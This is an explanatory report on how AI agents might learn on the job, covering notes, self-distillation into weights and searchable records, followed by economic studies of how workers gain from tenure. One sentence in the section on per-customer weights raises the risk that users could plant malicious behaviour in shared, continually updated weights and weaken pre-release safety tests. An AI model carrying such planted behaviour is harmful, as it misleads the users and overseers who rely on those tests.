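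Patel suggested a practical test to Amodei. Video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and he asked when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each spent six months on the job. Amodei's hunch was one to three years. He expected the AI to study past interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and to ask Patel and his staff questions. But he also thought researchers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. If an AI passed Patel's test after that, its success would not show that notes had been enough.

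## The view that experience must change the model itself

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who asked Amodei about video editors, thinks agents will never do whole jobs as well as people if they can only leave notes for the next run. He believes that what an agent learns at work has to end up in its weights. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer.

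Patel claims that written notes cannot pass on some skills, that text kept in the context window grows without limit as experience builds up, and that general understanding comes from compressing experience into weights. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

### The saxophone analogy

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel imagines a school that teaches the saxophone without letting anyone practise. A student tries to play once, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. The notes improve with each failure, but no student learns to play. Patel repeated the analogy in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), adding that even an endless line of beginners could not write a text that let the next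 one play well on the first try.

Playing the saxophone is a motor skill learned by repetition, whereas much office work is already done in text, and anyone who can read "Research cost codes are in the budget spreadsheet" can act on it. Patel's students are also complete beginners, while a language model has trained on vast amounts of writing and code before it reads any notes. It is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and reads the band's notes on tempos and solos. Those notes would probably help a good deal.

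But Patel's own examples involve editing, writing and coding, not motor skill. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at this work. When he rewrote a bad paragraph himself, the model's suggestions for the next one improved, but what it had learned about his style was lost when the session ended. He expects text summaries to be too brittle to preserve this kind of learning outside software engineering. Even there, Claude Code sometimes undid an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

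Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that users can do much more than write instructions. They can supply millions of tokens of context, build tools, and restart the model from the same state as often as they like. He suggests giving the model a set of Patel's past rewrites for the essays, and adding a code comment to explain why the lost optimisation is there. Examples can convey some of what a description misses, and a memory store can hold examples as easily as rules. The music analogy is a good reason to doubt that written instructions can teach every skill, but it doesn't show how much of a desk job resembles playing an instrument.

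### Storage in context and in training

As a model reads, it keeps intermediate results for every token so that it does not have to process the whole text again at each step. This working storage is called the key-value cache. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, his essay of June 2026, Patel calculates that the cache of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, grows by 320 KB with each token. For training, he divides the size of the weights by the amount of text the model learned from:

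$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\ \text{weights}\times 16\ \text{bits}}{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}\approx 0.075\ \text{bits per token}$$

Since 320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, the model stores roughly 35 million times as much per token in context as in training.

Keeping everything in the context window takes a lot of memory. The cache for a million tokens would need about 320 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the model's weights occupy. The cache also grows with every day's work, whereas training doesn't make the weights any larger.

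The comparison is much less informative about knowledge. The 0.075 bits is an average that would halve if Meta had trained the same model on twice as much text, and it does not measure what the model learned from any particular token. Most of the 320 KB is also disposable, because the system can rebuild it by reading the text again. Stored notes take up cache only when the scaffold puts them in the context window. A playbook as long as the one in Daedalus, about 3,100 tokens, would need around 1 GB of cache. Patel's figures are therefore a good argument against carrying every old trajectory forward, but only a weak argument against keeping short notes.

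A ratio also cannot show that compression produces understanding, so Patel relies on human psychology for that claim. He says people get better at a job by keeping a few intuitions rather than a record of every day, and that some people with extraordinary recall of random numbers struggle with abstraction. Jessy Lin, a co-founder of Engram, whose business is training companies' knowledge into weights, makes a related argument in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Lin says a model will not get very far if it has to look up basic facts before each step of its reasoning. Consolidating notes also compresses them, so the disagreement is about whether compressing into weights does something that compressing into text cannot.

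### Distilling a session into the weights

One method Patel favours is on-policy self-distillation, in which a single model serves as both teacher and student. If the expense agent has worked for a week, the teacher is the model with the week's record in its context window, and the student is the same model without that record.

1. The student attempts a Research claim and leaves the cost code blank.
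2. The teacher, with the record in view, works out how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's attempt. It gives the blank field a low probability.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the student's probabilities move closer to the teacher's.
4. After enough attempts, the student fills in the code without the record.

"On-policy" means the model trains on its own attempts, so it learns to correct the mistakes it actually makes. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given text, and Patel objects that nobody gets better at a job by memorising a transcript of it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, usually gives one score for a whole attempt, while distillation gives feedback on every token.

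Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the teacher an expert's demonstration c for each task x and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

Here π_θ(·|x) is the student's probability distribution over responses, π(·|x,c) is the teacher's, and the divergence D_KL is zero when the two match. The researchers used this method to teach a seven-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% after further training on the articles alone. The original model scored 91% when it was given the right article. For facts like these, giving the model the right document worked at least as well as changing its weights,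 although real retrieval is rarely perfect.

Self-distillation also depends on learning from context, the ability that Patel considers insufficient. In a test of choosing software tools, the model succeeded 42% of the time on its own and 100% with a demonstration in its context window, which made it a good teacher. A smaller model with three billion parameters learned too little from demonstrations to teach itself well. The method can help a model retain what it can already do with the record in its context window, so the record does not have to stay there and add to the context. However, the student has no source of skill beyond what the teacher got from reading.

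Patel's other proposal is for a model to build a simulation of its work, practice different strategies there and update its weights towards the ones that succeed. He calls this dreaming, a term that companies also use for something quite different, the consolidation of notes. His precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that he thinks would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. It learns more in that time by playing dozens of simulated games for every real step. Daedalus also rehearses invented tasks, but it stores the results as text. Patel considers dreaming much more speculative than distillation because a workplace is far harder to simulate than a game.

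### Forgetting and scarce examples

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Training on a new task changes weights to reduce errors on that task, even if an older skill depended on them. The resulting loss of old abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on three skills in turn. With supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once training moved to the next, but with self-distillation it kept all three.

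*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reported, after training a model on programming problems, that a form of the method avoids catastrophic forgetting. Later results are less encouraging. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same form to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. The model's score on competition mathematics rose from 32.71% to 56.42%, then fell to 34.38% by the end of the sequence. Its tool-use score was about 49% before any training and 9.93% at the end. When the teacher was continually updated from the student, scores fell almost to zero. With reinforcement learning, the model improved less in mathematics and science at first but ended above its starting level in every category.

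Wang and colleagues suggest that feedback on every token reinforces the teacher's errors and habits along with its knowledge. In October, *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) reported that a method called grafting did better than self-distillation on both new and old tasks, even though it trains on data the model did not generate. Researchers have several promising methods but do not yet agree on what prevents forgetting.

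A separate problem is the shortage of examples. A clerk can learn from one rejected claim, and so can a model that reads a note about it, but training the weights takes many small adjustments over many examples. Patel points to the code-completion model in Cursor, a programming tool, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the single goal of predicting which edits users will accept. One company's expense claims supply only a tiny fraction of that many examples.

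Separate weights for each customer would avoid the leaks that Letta warns about, but they are expensive. Chips run a large model efficiently only when thousands of requests share the same weights, and Patel estimates that a fully separate copy for one person might cost a hundred times as much or more. Engram instead trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each team and adds it to a shared model. Its other founder, Dan Biderman, admits that constantly changing facts are hard to imprint in weights.

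Constant updates would also make safety harder to check. Patel notes that tests before release are of little use if a model changes every day, and that users might plant malicious behaviour in weights that everyone shares.

### Notes and weights on the same puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far. It uses ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer from examples the hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The puzzles need no motor skill or specialist knowledge, so they avoid the main weakness of the saxophone analogy.

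An agent worked through 200 rounds, made up of 25 puzzles that each came up eight times with a new grid. Every wrong answer or request for a demonstration cost one point, and failing a round cost the full 16. The researchers then froze the agent and tested it on new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles and on 100 puzzles with rules it had never met. They calculated the share of its costs that experience had saved:

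$$S=\frac{U_0-U}{U_0}$$

U is the average cost after the 200 rounds, and U₀ is the cost for the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle.

The learner was a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and its teacher was the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. For the weight training, the learner played and the teacher supplied the reply it would have given at each point in the game. For the notes, the teacher played the puzzles itself and wrote programs and advice.

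| What the small model had to work with | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The teacher's notes and programs, with guidance on using them | 34% | −5% |
| All 71 of the teacher's files in the context window | 64% | 2% |
| Weights trained on the teacher's replies | 57% | 29% |

With all the files in view, the model did about as well on familiar puzzles as after training. On unfamiliar puzzles, only training helped measurably, raising the number solved from between 13 and 26 out of 100 to between 47 and 52. This is what Patel would predict, since the notes supplied particular solutions while training improved the ability to find new ones.

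GLM's notes did not become more general when Lenton and colleagues told it to build its programs from small functions that other puzzles could reuse. Of the 25 programs it saved, 21 simply called a complete solution to one puzzle. Earlier work with ARC puzzles offers only slight evidence to the contrary. In *ArcMemo* (2025), a system that kept adding written concepts during a test scored 70.0% after two rounds of retries, compared with 67.7% for a fixed memory, but it scored slightly lower than the fixed memory without retries.

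However, the trained model also received far more information. The teacher's replies totaled 21.3 million tokens, or 162 times the small model's context window, while the 71 files totaled about 89,000. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of using weights from that of the extra information. Some of the gain also came from learning to operate the scaffold. The untrained model solved only 18 unfamiliar puzzles in the scaffold, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up.

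Training on 200 rounds of puzzles took 263 GPU-hours and cost about $1,250, including the teacher's replies. It also needed a stronger model to learn from, which the best models do not have. When the small model learned only from games it had won, progress stalled. Self-distillation left it worse than before, because it often mistook the teacher's suggested move for one already made. To guard against forgetting, the system repeatedly trained on all its earlier games, so it still needed an outside store of past experience.

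Pooling the experience from two users' puzzles raised the saving on unfamiliar puzzles from 29% to 40%, and Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, puts the success rate at about 62%. The improvement fits Patel's expectation that copies of a model will share what they learn.

### General skill and local facts

People who favour notes can accept all of these results. In their view, developers supply general skill through training, and an agent at work needs only local facts, which notes can hold. GLM fits this description quite well. It solved about 96 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles without any memory, and once it was told to save a program for each puzzle, its notes cut its costs on the familiar ones by 74%. Training a skill once for all customers is also much cheaper than having each company teach it again.

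Patel answers this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He agrees that developers should train models to use common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of a job depends on skills specific to one company. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this missed the point because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and it would not be worth building a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task. Human workers learn such things from a little feedback, and they need to do so many times a day.

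The macrophage is a better example than the saxophone because recognising one is part of a real job, specific to one workplace and hard to describe in words. It still doesn't prove that the weights have to change. A model might learn to recognise that laboratory's macrophages from a few dozen labelled pictures in its context window, and the laboratory could keep those pictures in a memory store. In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast tasks, and that for most useful work, something other than learning on the job was holding AI back. As models improve at everything else, more will depend on how much of what a workplace teaches can be written down, like the cost-code rule, and how much is hard to describe, like recognising a macrophage.

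## The view that agents should search full records instead of lessons

Written notes and retrained weights both compress experience before anyone knows what the next task will be. Some researchers and developers would rather keep the full record of every run and have the agent search it when a question comes up. They argue that whoever writes a lesson has to guess what will matter later and can leave out a detail that a later run needs. The expense agent's first lesson, for example, left out where the cost codes were, although the full record of that run included their location.

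Searching records uses far fewer tokens than loading every old trajectory into the context window, which was the token-heavy option in the Microsoft test. The records stay on disk, and the agent reads only what its searches return.

### Kumar's event log

Arjun Kumar argues for this approach in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (2026). Kumar's agent searches its own event log, a chronological record of messages, actions and results that the system adds to but never edits. The agent also queries the log in SQL, the standard language for databases. With such a log, the expense agent could list every Research claim that the finance system rejected and then read what it changed before each claim was accepted.

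The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods such as search and learning outperform systems built on human knowledge of a field. Kumar thinks such methods also outperform memory systems whose designers decide in advance what to extract. One of his examples of these systems is Mem0, which has a model turn each exchange into standalone facts and drops the original wording.

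Kumar reports that querying the log matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that the results improved with more capable models. On strong models, consolidating notes gave no improvement over using the logs. He attributes this to search putting off compression until the agent knows the question and can decide which details to drop. He published these results in December 2026 on the website of his company, Hatchery, which has a product for developers and therefore a commercial interest in how they build agents.

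An agent that puts off compressing its records also has to repeat that work for each task. If the expense agent files fifty Research claims, it has to find and interpret the same rejection fifty times, when it could have followed a single line in a playbook.

### Recalling a fact

Other researchers have tested raw records against processed memory, mostly with questions about long conversations. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call any processing of a record "a bet placed before the question is known". Their system, REFIND, leaves the chat history unmodified and gives the agent a keyword search. The agent can search up to four times, changing its keywords or limiting the dates after each set of results. Each search skips conversations that earlier searches returned and shows the two exchanges on either side of a match. The agent saves useful passages,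 and a separate step answers the question from them.

REFIND ranks each exchange c by its own keyword match and by how well its whole conversation matches, then adds the two:

$$\text{score}(c)=\frac{1}{60+r_1(c)}+\frac{1}{60+r_2(c)}$$

Here r₁ is the rank of the exchange and r₂ is the rank of the conversation. An exchange ranked eighth in the best-matching conversation scores 0.031, while the top-ranked exchange in a conversation ranked thirtieth scores 0.028. A brief mention of a cost code in a long discussion of Research claims can therefore rank above a stronger match in an irrelevant conversation.

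On six sets of questions, 2,800 in all, REFIND averaged 58.2%. HippoRAG 2, which links facts in a graph, averaged 53.2%, and a single keyword search averaged 48.8%. All three used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Much of REFIND's advantage over the single search came from letting the agent search more than once. But every system did badly on questions that required chaining together several facts, some of which later messages had changed. REFIND scored 8.8% on these, and no other system scored above 7%.

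The quality of the search can decide such comparisons. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems with search over raw conversations. On one benchmark, the best memory system answered 64.0% of the questions, while raw search answered 63.2% with an older embedding model and 78.0% with a newer one. On a second benchmark, the best raw search had a smaller lead over the best memory system, 56.2% to 53.9%.

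Zhou and colleagues also bypassed each system's search step to check whether its memory still held the information needed to answer the questions. Some systems had lost that information while building their memories, as critics of lessons predict, and others had kept it but could not find it. With the search method and the amount of text held equal, memory systems did better at recognising questions that the history could not answer, but only by two questions out of 30.

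*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) found much the same across four benchmarks. Searching the raw history came first in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model, and even complete access to the processed memories did not match access to the original evidence. The case for keeping the record is therefore strong when an agent needs to recall what a user said, but an employee's experience consists of more than answers to questions about the past.

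### Combining facts from many documents

Search has more trouble when no single document contains the answer. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares search alone with search plus a wiki, a set of linked topic pages that an agent compiles in advance. Two accounts of the comparison give different scores. Park's Korean-language post *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) reports that the model Claude Opus 5, answering 25 questions about company documents, met 61% of the grading criteria with the wiki and search, and 53% with search alone. Lorica reports 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone, on questions about mergers that required facts from several documents.

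The merger questions could be some of the 25 or a separate test, so the two pairs of scores are not rival measurements of the same thing. The wiki scores higher in both, by 8 points and 14 points. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the first set has so few questions.

Park reports that the wiki made no clear difference on a task the agent could mostly solve from single documents. Building and maintaining the wiki also takes extra computation, and Lorica warns that a wiki can grow larger than the documents it summarises.

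These results seem to conflict with those from conversations. Zhou and colleagues found that raw search beat the best memory system even on questions that drew on several sessions, by 74.4% to 69.4% on one benchmark and 65.5% to 55.4% on the other. But both the materials and the designs differ. Most of the memory systems answered from their processed entries, whereas the agent with the wiki could still search the original documents. Anthropic's result supports adding a compiled layer to the record, but not discarding the record.

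### Lessons used once and discarded

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) contains the most relevant test for agents that act rather than answer questions. It proposes a method called Anti-Persistence, which keeps every trajectory and its outcome but never stores a lesson. When a task arrives, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks and may use them to write guidance for that task, which it deletes after use.

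The agent chooses among four ways of using its records:

- It can read the records directly.
- It can extract patterns of action from up to five successful runs.
- It can work out a broader plan from successful runs.
- It can list mistakes to avoid from up to five failed runs, with one success for contrast.

To choose, the system looks at up to ten similar past attempts and gives each approach μ a score:

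$$U(\mu)=\hat r(\mu)+0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{\max(n_\mu,1)}}$$

N is the number of past attempts the agent looked at, and n_μ is how many of them used that approach. The first term is the approach's average reward, with more weight on similar and recent attempts. A success counts as 1, or 0.95 if the agent needed an extra model call to write guidance. The second term favours approaches with little evidence. If the agent looked at ten attempts, an approach tried once gets a bonus of 0.76, and one tried four times gets 0.38.

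Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. They gave each agent ten rounds of practice, then measured its success on tasks it had not practised. The table gives average success rates over the three kinds of task, with three repetitions of each.

| What the agent kept | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | Average |
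|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Records | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

Agents with stored lessons scored higher than agents with no memory, but agents with records scored higher still, and adding lessons to the records lowered the average score. The highest scores came from Anti-Persistence, in which agents wrote lessons for the current task. This counts against the simplest version of the search view, in which old records are all an agent needs. Anti-Persistence also used the fewest model calls on average of the four designs with memory, partly because its agents sometimes skipped writing lessons and partly because some of its runs were shorter.

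A narrower test isolated the effect of storage. The agent wrote guidance the same way each time, then either discarded it or saved it for later tasks. Llama succeeded on 54.7% of household chores when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it. Qwen succeeded on 96.0% and 92.7%, respectively. Discarding the guidance also improved both models' results on shopping tasks.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the harm to a loop in which a wrong lesson shapes a run, and the agent then draws the same lesson from the record of that run. Discarding the lessons weakens this loop but does not end it, because the records still contain what the agent did when it followed wrong ones.

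The advantage was nearly gone with Gemma, which had the highest scores without memory. Gemma did about as well with stored lessons and records together as with temporary guidance, and slightly better than with records alone. Kumar found that consolidation stopped helping as models got stronger, but in this study stored lessons hurt the weakest model most. A company using a much better model than these three might see little difference between keeping its lessons and rewriting them each time.

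### Coding agents and their old transcripts

A developer writing as theahura (2026) reports in *Agentics* that their company, which makes the agent software Nori, had built a whole product on the idea that transcripts of coding sessions were more valuable than the code. After months of testing on real programming work, the company found "zero performance benefit" from letting agents search those transcripts when they had other sources of context. Access may even have made the agents slightly worse.

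The company's agents write detailed messages with each code change and keep thorough documentation, and they are told to read both before starting work. theahura thinks these documents already hold most of what was valuable in the transcripts. An agent that searches the transcripts then spends tokens on things it has already read and on details an earlier agent decided weren't worth writing down.

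The post gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large an effect the tests could have missed. The company sells agent software, but this finding undercut one of its own products, which makes it more credible than a result that helped sales. The post also addresses a different question from Anti-Persistence, which examined whether records should replace lessons, in simulations where the agent had no other account of its past. Nori's developers wanted to know whether records add anything once good notes exist.

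Agents wrote those notes during the work, so the result gives some support to Jay's view that agents can record what matters, but less support for letting them do so unsupervised. Every week, Nori's bots review the company's code changes, messages and files and propose updates to the instructions that its agents share. People accept fewer than 20% of the proposals. theahura concludes that the rest would have made the model worse, though a reviewer might also reject a harmless update because it is unnecessary.

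A reader who runs a curated marketplace objected that notes can lose the reason for a decision. Staff there might correct listings by hand dozens of times before someone fixes the software, and a later agent that reads about only one of those corrections could mistake it for the whole reason for the fix. A full record helps only if it includes the manual corrections, which may never have appeared in any agent's transcript.

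### Applying rules and following procedures

People at work usually give an experienced colleague a task and expect them to apply the relevant rules, rather than asking them to recite those rules. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this, using requests that never mention the relevant memory. In one test, a user remarks during an outage review that every public part of a web service must limit how often people can call it. Much later, the user asks for a new password-reset function. The agent passes if it adds the limit without a reminder.

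Other tests had no stated rule. The history showed a team handling four incidents with the same steps, or writing several pieces of code with the same conventions, and the agent had to continue the pattern.

The best system depended on the kind of knowledge. LangMem, which stores short extracted facts, did best at applying stated rules. BRIDGE, a simpler system that Liu and colleagues built, did best at continuing patterns. It summarises each block of conversation but keeps the original text, and for each request it supplies three blocks in full and seven as summaries. LangMem's extracted facts had lost the form of the examples. For instance, a note that "errors include a code and a message" conveys less than the original code.

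BRIDGE was weak with rules because the model often didn't use the rules that BRIDGE retrieved. The search found the right block in all 20 scenarios that the researchers checked. Presenting the rule more prominently closed most of the gap, without changing what BRIDGE stored or retrieved. Showing all ten blocks in full also improved the use of rules by 13 points. Each test had only 20 scenarios, but the pattern held when the researchers tried other professions and models.

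For the expense agent, this suggests keeping the cost-code rule as a short instruction and the old claims as examples of how to file unusual claims. Despite his title, Kumar recommends something similar, in which an agent derives a hierarchy of summaries and other views from an event log that never changes. Anthropic also keeps the original transcripts beneath its notes and wiki. Park says the transcripts let an agent go back to what it observed when a note turns out to be wrong.

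## What employees gain from tenure

Supporters of lessons, retrained weights and searchable records all want to give an agent what an employee gains from years in a job. Labour economists have tried to measure that gain for about four decades, mostly through pay, because payrolls and surveys cover far more jobs than records of individual output do. Wages tend to rise with tenure, but economists still disagree about how much of the rise reflects skill, and how much of that skill is useful at only one employer.

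### Why pay can rise without skill

Suppose a company hires ten expense clerks. Five suit the work and process 12 claims an hour, the other five process 8, and none ever gets faster. Nobody can tell the two groups apart at first, but within a year the slower five leave for jobs that suit them better, which raises average output from 10 claims an hour to 12. If pay follows output, a survey would show clerks with a year's tenure earning 20% more than new ones, even though nobody has learned anything.

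Jovanovic argued in 1979 that neither worker nor employer knows at the start how productive the worker will be in a particular job, and that people leave when the match turns out to be poor. *Wage and Job Mobility of Young Workers* found that differences in match quality explained almost as much of the variation in new workers' wages as lasting differences between workers did. But match quality could not explain why people left after more than two or three years, by which time both sides presumably know whether the match is good.

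Another explanation, which Lazear offered in the same year, is that employers may hold back part of a worker's pay until later. For example, a clerk whose work is worth $50,000 every year might earn $40,000 in the early years and $60,000 in the later ones. A clerk dismissed for slacking would then lose the best-paid part of the career. According to Balan, the theory applies where monitoring staff is costly. Balan also argues that such arrangements have declined, mainly because US law banned mandatory retirement, which had let employers end the expensive years on a fixed date.

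If Jovanovic is right, part of a veteran's advantage over the average new hire comes from other people having left, and a memory store cannot reproduce that. Lazear's theory, which can be true of the same office, implies that some of the veteran's higher pay buys no extra skill.

### Ten years of tenure in the wage equation

Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026), in *Returns to Tenure*, review 47 studies, most of which start from some version of this equation:

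$$\ln w_{it}=\alpha+f(T_{it})+g(X_{it})+u_{it}$$

Here w is the wage of worker i in year t, T is the worker's tenure with the current employer, and X is their experience with all employers. The function f is the return to tenure. The last term, u, includes everything else that affects the wage, such as ability and how well the worker and employer suit each other. Because the wage is in logarithms, an effect of 0.10 means the wage is about 10.5% higher.

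Each year in the same job adds one year to both tenure and total work experience. If a clerk's pay rises by 3% a year in that job, the rise could come from tenure, experience or both. Only job changes separate the two, because tenure returns to zero while experience does not. But people do not change jobs at random, so estimates based on those changes can be biased.

Robert Topel's 1991 study measured how fast pay rises within a job, which reflects both experience and tenure, and then compared the starting pay of new hires with different amounts of experience. New hires have no tenure, so this comparison estimates the effect of experience alone. If a clerk's pay rises 3% a year within a job, and each earlier year of work raises a new clerk's starting pay by 1%, the other 2 points come from tenure. This assumes that experienced people are no better matched to their new jobs than beginners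 are. If they are better matched, the method overstates the effect of experience and understates that of tenure.

Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko had taken a different approach in 1987, using only the variation in tenure within each job. If a worker is surveyed in each of the first five years of a job, the average tenure is three years, and the deviations from it are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. These add up to zero whether the match is good or bad, so they cannot be correlated with any fixed quality of the match. The estimates can still be biased if something that changes over time, such as the employer's fortunes, affects both wages and tenure.

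Both studies used the same long-running survey of American households, but their estimates differed widely. Altonji and Shakotko's preferred estimate of the wage gain from ten years of tenure was 0.066, or about 7%. Topel's was about 25%, according to *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile*. For someone who would otherwise earn $50,000, the first estimate implies an extra $3,400 a year and the second an extra $12,500.

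In *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, Altonji and Williams (2005) used similar data and estimated the return to tenure at 0.11, or about 12%. They attributed Topel's higher figure to the difference in method, to his pairing of wages with tenure from a different year, and to his use of a second survey to remove economy-wide wage growth. They thought even 0.11 was probably too high because of the wage measure that all three studies used, but they also concluded that the return had probably risen over time.

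Newer data have not settled the question. Theodoropoulos and Singleton collected estimates of how much ten years of tenure raises pay. These range from about zero to nearly 30%, with many between zero and 5%. They also tried several methods on one set of British payroll records, covering 154,199 jobs at private companies from 2005 to 2020. Altonji and Shakotko's method gave a return of nearly 7% after ten years. A method that allowed each job its own fixed level of pay gave no measurable return for almost two decades, and then a slightly negative one.

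Some errors make the return to tenure look smaller than it is. Companies tend to raise pay and hire more people in good years, so average tenure falls just as wages rise. In German and Portuguese data, correcting for this raised the estimates by 20 to 40%. A return of 5% would become 6% or 7%, which is still much closer to Altonji and Shakotko's figure than to Topel's.

### Skills that move with the worker

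A clerk who spends ten years in one finance department also spends ten years in one industry and one occupation, doing much the same tasks. If an equation includes only tenure with the employer, it can attribute to that tenure gains that come from skills the clerk could use elsewhere.

Neal (1995), in *Industry-Specific Human Capital*, used surveys to study workers who had lost their jobs through events such as a plant closing. Among those who found work in the same industry, years at the old company raised pay at the new one by about as much as current tenure appears to raise pay in ordinary wage comparisons. Skills useful only at the old company would not have had this effect. Workers who switched industries took larger pay losses, especially if they had long experience or tenure. Neal concluded that firm-specific factors may contribute little to the rise in pay with tenure.

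*Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* reached a similar result by adding each worker's years in the industry to the wage equation. The return to tenure with the employer then almost disappeared, although this varied between occupations.

In *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) found that five years in an occupation was associated with wages 12% to 20% higher. After they accounted for time in an occupation, time with an employer or in an industry mattered relatively little for wages.

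Experience in an occupation may matter because it builds skill in particular activities, which economists call task-specific human capital. This skill is useful wherever the same activities come up. An expense clerk and a payroll clerk, for example, both check figures against rules and chase missing documents. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson scored the jobs in an official US catalogue on four basic skills. Displaced workers' wage losses followed changes in this mix of skills more closely than changes of industry or occupation. German social-security records from 1975 to 2001 show that time in an old occupation counts for more in a new one that needs similar skills. Among German university graduates, task-specific skill accounts for at least 40% of the wage growth that comes from accumulating skill.

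These findings should encourage people who think notes can replace tenure, because if most of what an employee learns is portable, the memory store needs to add less to what is already in the model's weights.

But firm-specific knowledge may be valuable even when it adds little to pay. No other company would pay a clerk extra for knowing that Research claims need a cost code, so the current employer has little reason to do so either. Theodoropoulos and Singleton describe a survey of Danish firms in which managers reported that productivity rose faster with tenure than wages did. The managers also considered earlier experience elsewhere an imperfect substitute for tenure. Measuring the value of firm-specific knowledge therefore requires looking at people's work as well as their pay.

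### Windshield installers

*Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) uses monthly records of how many windshields each installer fitted at Safelite, an American car-glass company, between January 1994 and July 1995. Installers typically drove to customers and worked alone, so the count measures one person's output. The records cover 3,707 workers, 1,225 of them from their first month.

After a year on the job, installers produced 53% more than they themselves had at the start. Those on hourly wages improved the most, by 62%, but their pay did not rise with tenure during their first 19 months, so payroll data alone would not have shown the improvement.

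The company's installers also illustrate Jovanovic's argument. Among those paid hourly, installers who left within six months produced 37% less in their first month than those who stayed, although they earned only 6% less. The leavers also improved more slowly. As a result, a simple comparison of newer and longer-serving installers makes the early rise in output look more than 50% steeper than it was for individual installers.

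Windshield installers' output peaked in the second year and then declined. For those on hourly wages, it fell over the long run from 2.2 windshields a day to 1.6, while their pay kept rising. Shaw and Lazear think boredom is a more likely cause than lost skill. Lazear's theory of deferred wages would also allow pay to rise while output falls.

During the study, Safelite switched its installers from hourly wages to piece rates, which pay for each windshield. The same people then produced 18% more. In an earlier study of the change, Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44%. That increase probably reflects both greater effort and the company attracting more productive workers. Some of a veteran's apparent skill may therefore be a response to how the company pays.

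Installing windshields is a simple job, and Shaw and Lazear expect more complex work to have a longer learning curve. Weiss found that newly hired production workers had an even shorter learning curve than the windshield installers, improving quickly for the first few months but not noticeably after the sixth. However, Theodoropoulos and Singleton report that in Belgian companies, a longer-serving workforce raised productivity more in routine, less complex work. A complex job may take longer to learn, but more of that learning may come from earlier education and jobs.

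Shaw and Lazear could not separate the installers' knowledge of Safelite from their skill at fitting glass, because all of them worked for that company. Researchers need to study people who do the same work in more than one organization to tell the two apart.

### Surgeons and analysts in more than one firm

Some cardiac surgeons operate at several hospitals during the same period. They bring the same training and skill to each one, so general skill is unlikely to explain differences in their results between hospitals. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, used this to test how much of a surgeon's performance carries over from one hospital to another.

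The quality of a surgeon's work at a hospital improved significantly with the number of procedures the surgeon had recently done there, according to findings quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009). Procedures at other hospitals brought no significant improvement. Huckman and Pisano had preliminary evidence that the difference came from familiarity with a hospital's assets, which might include its equipment, its routines and the people in the operating theatre.

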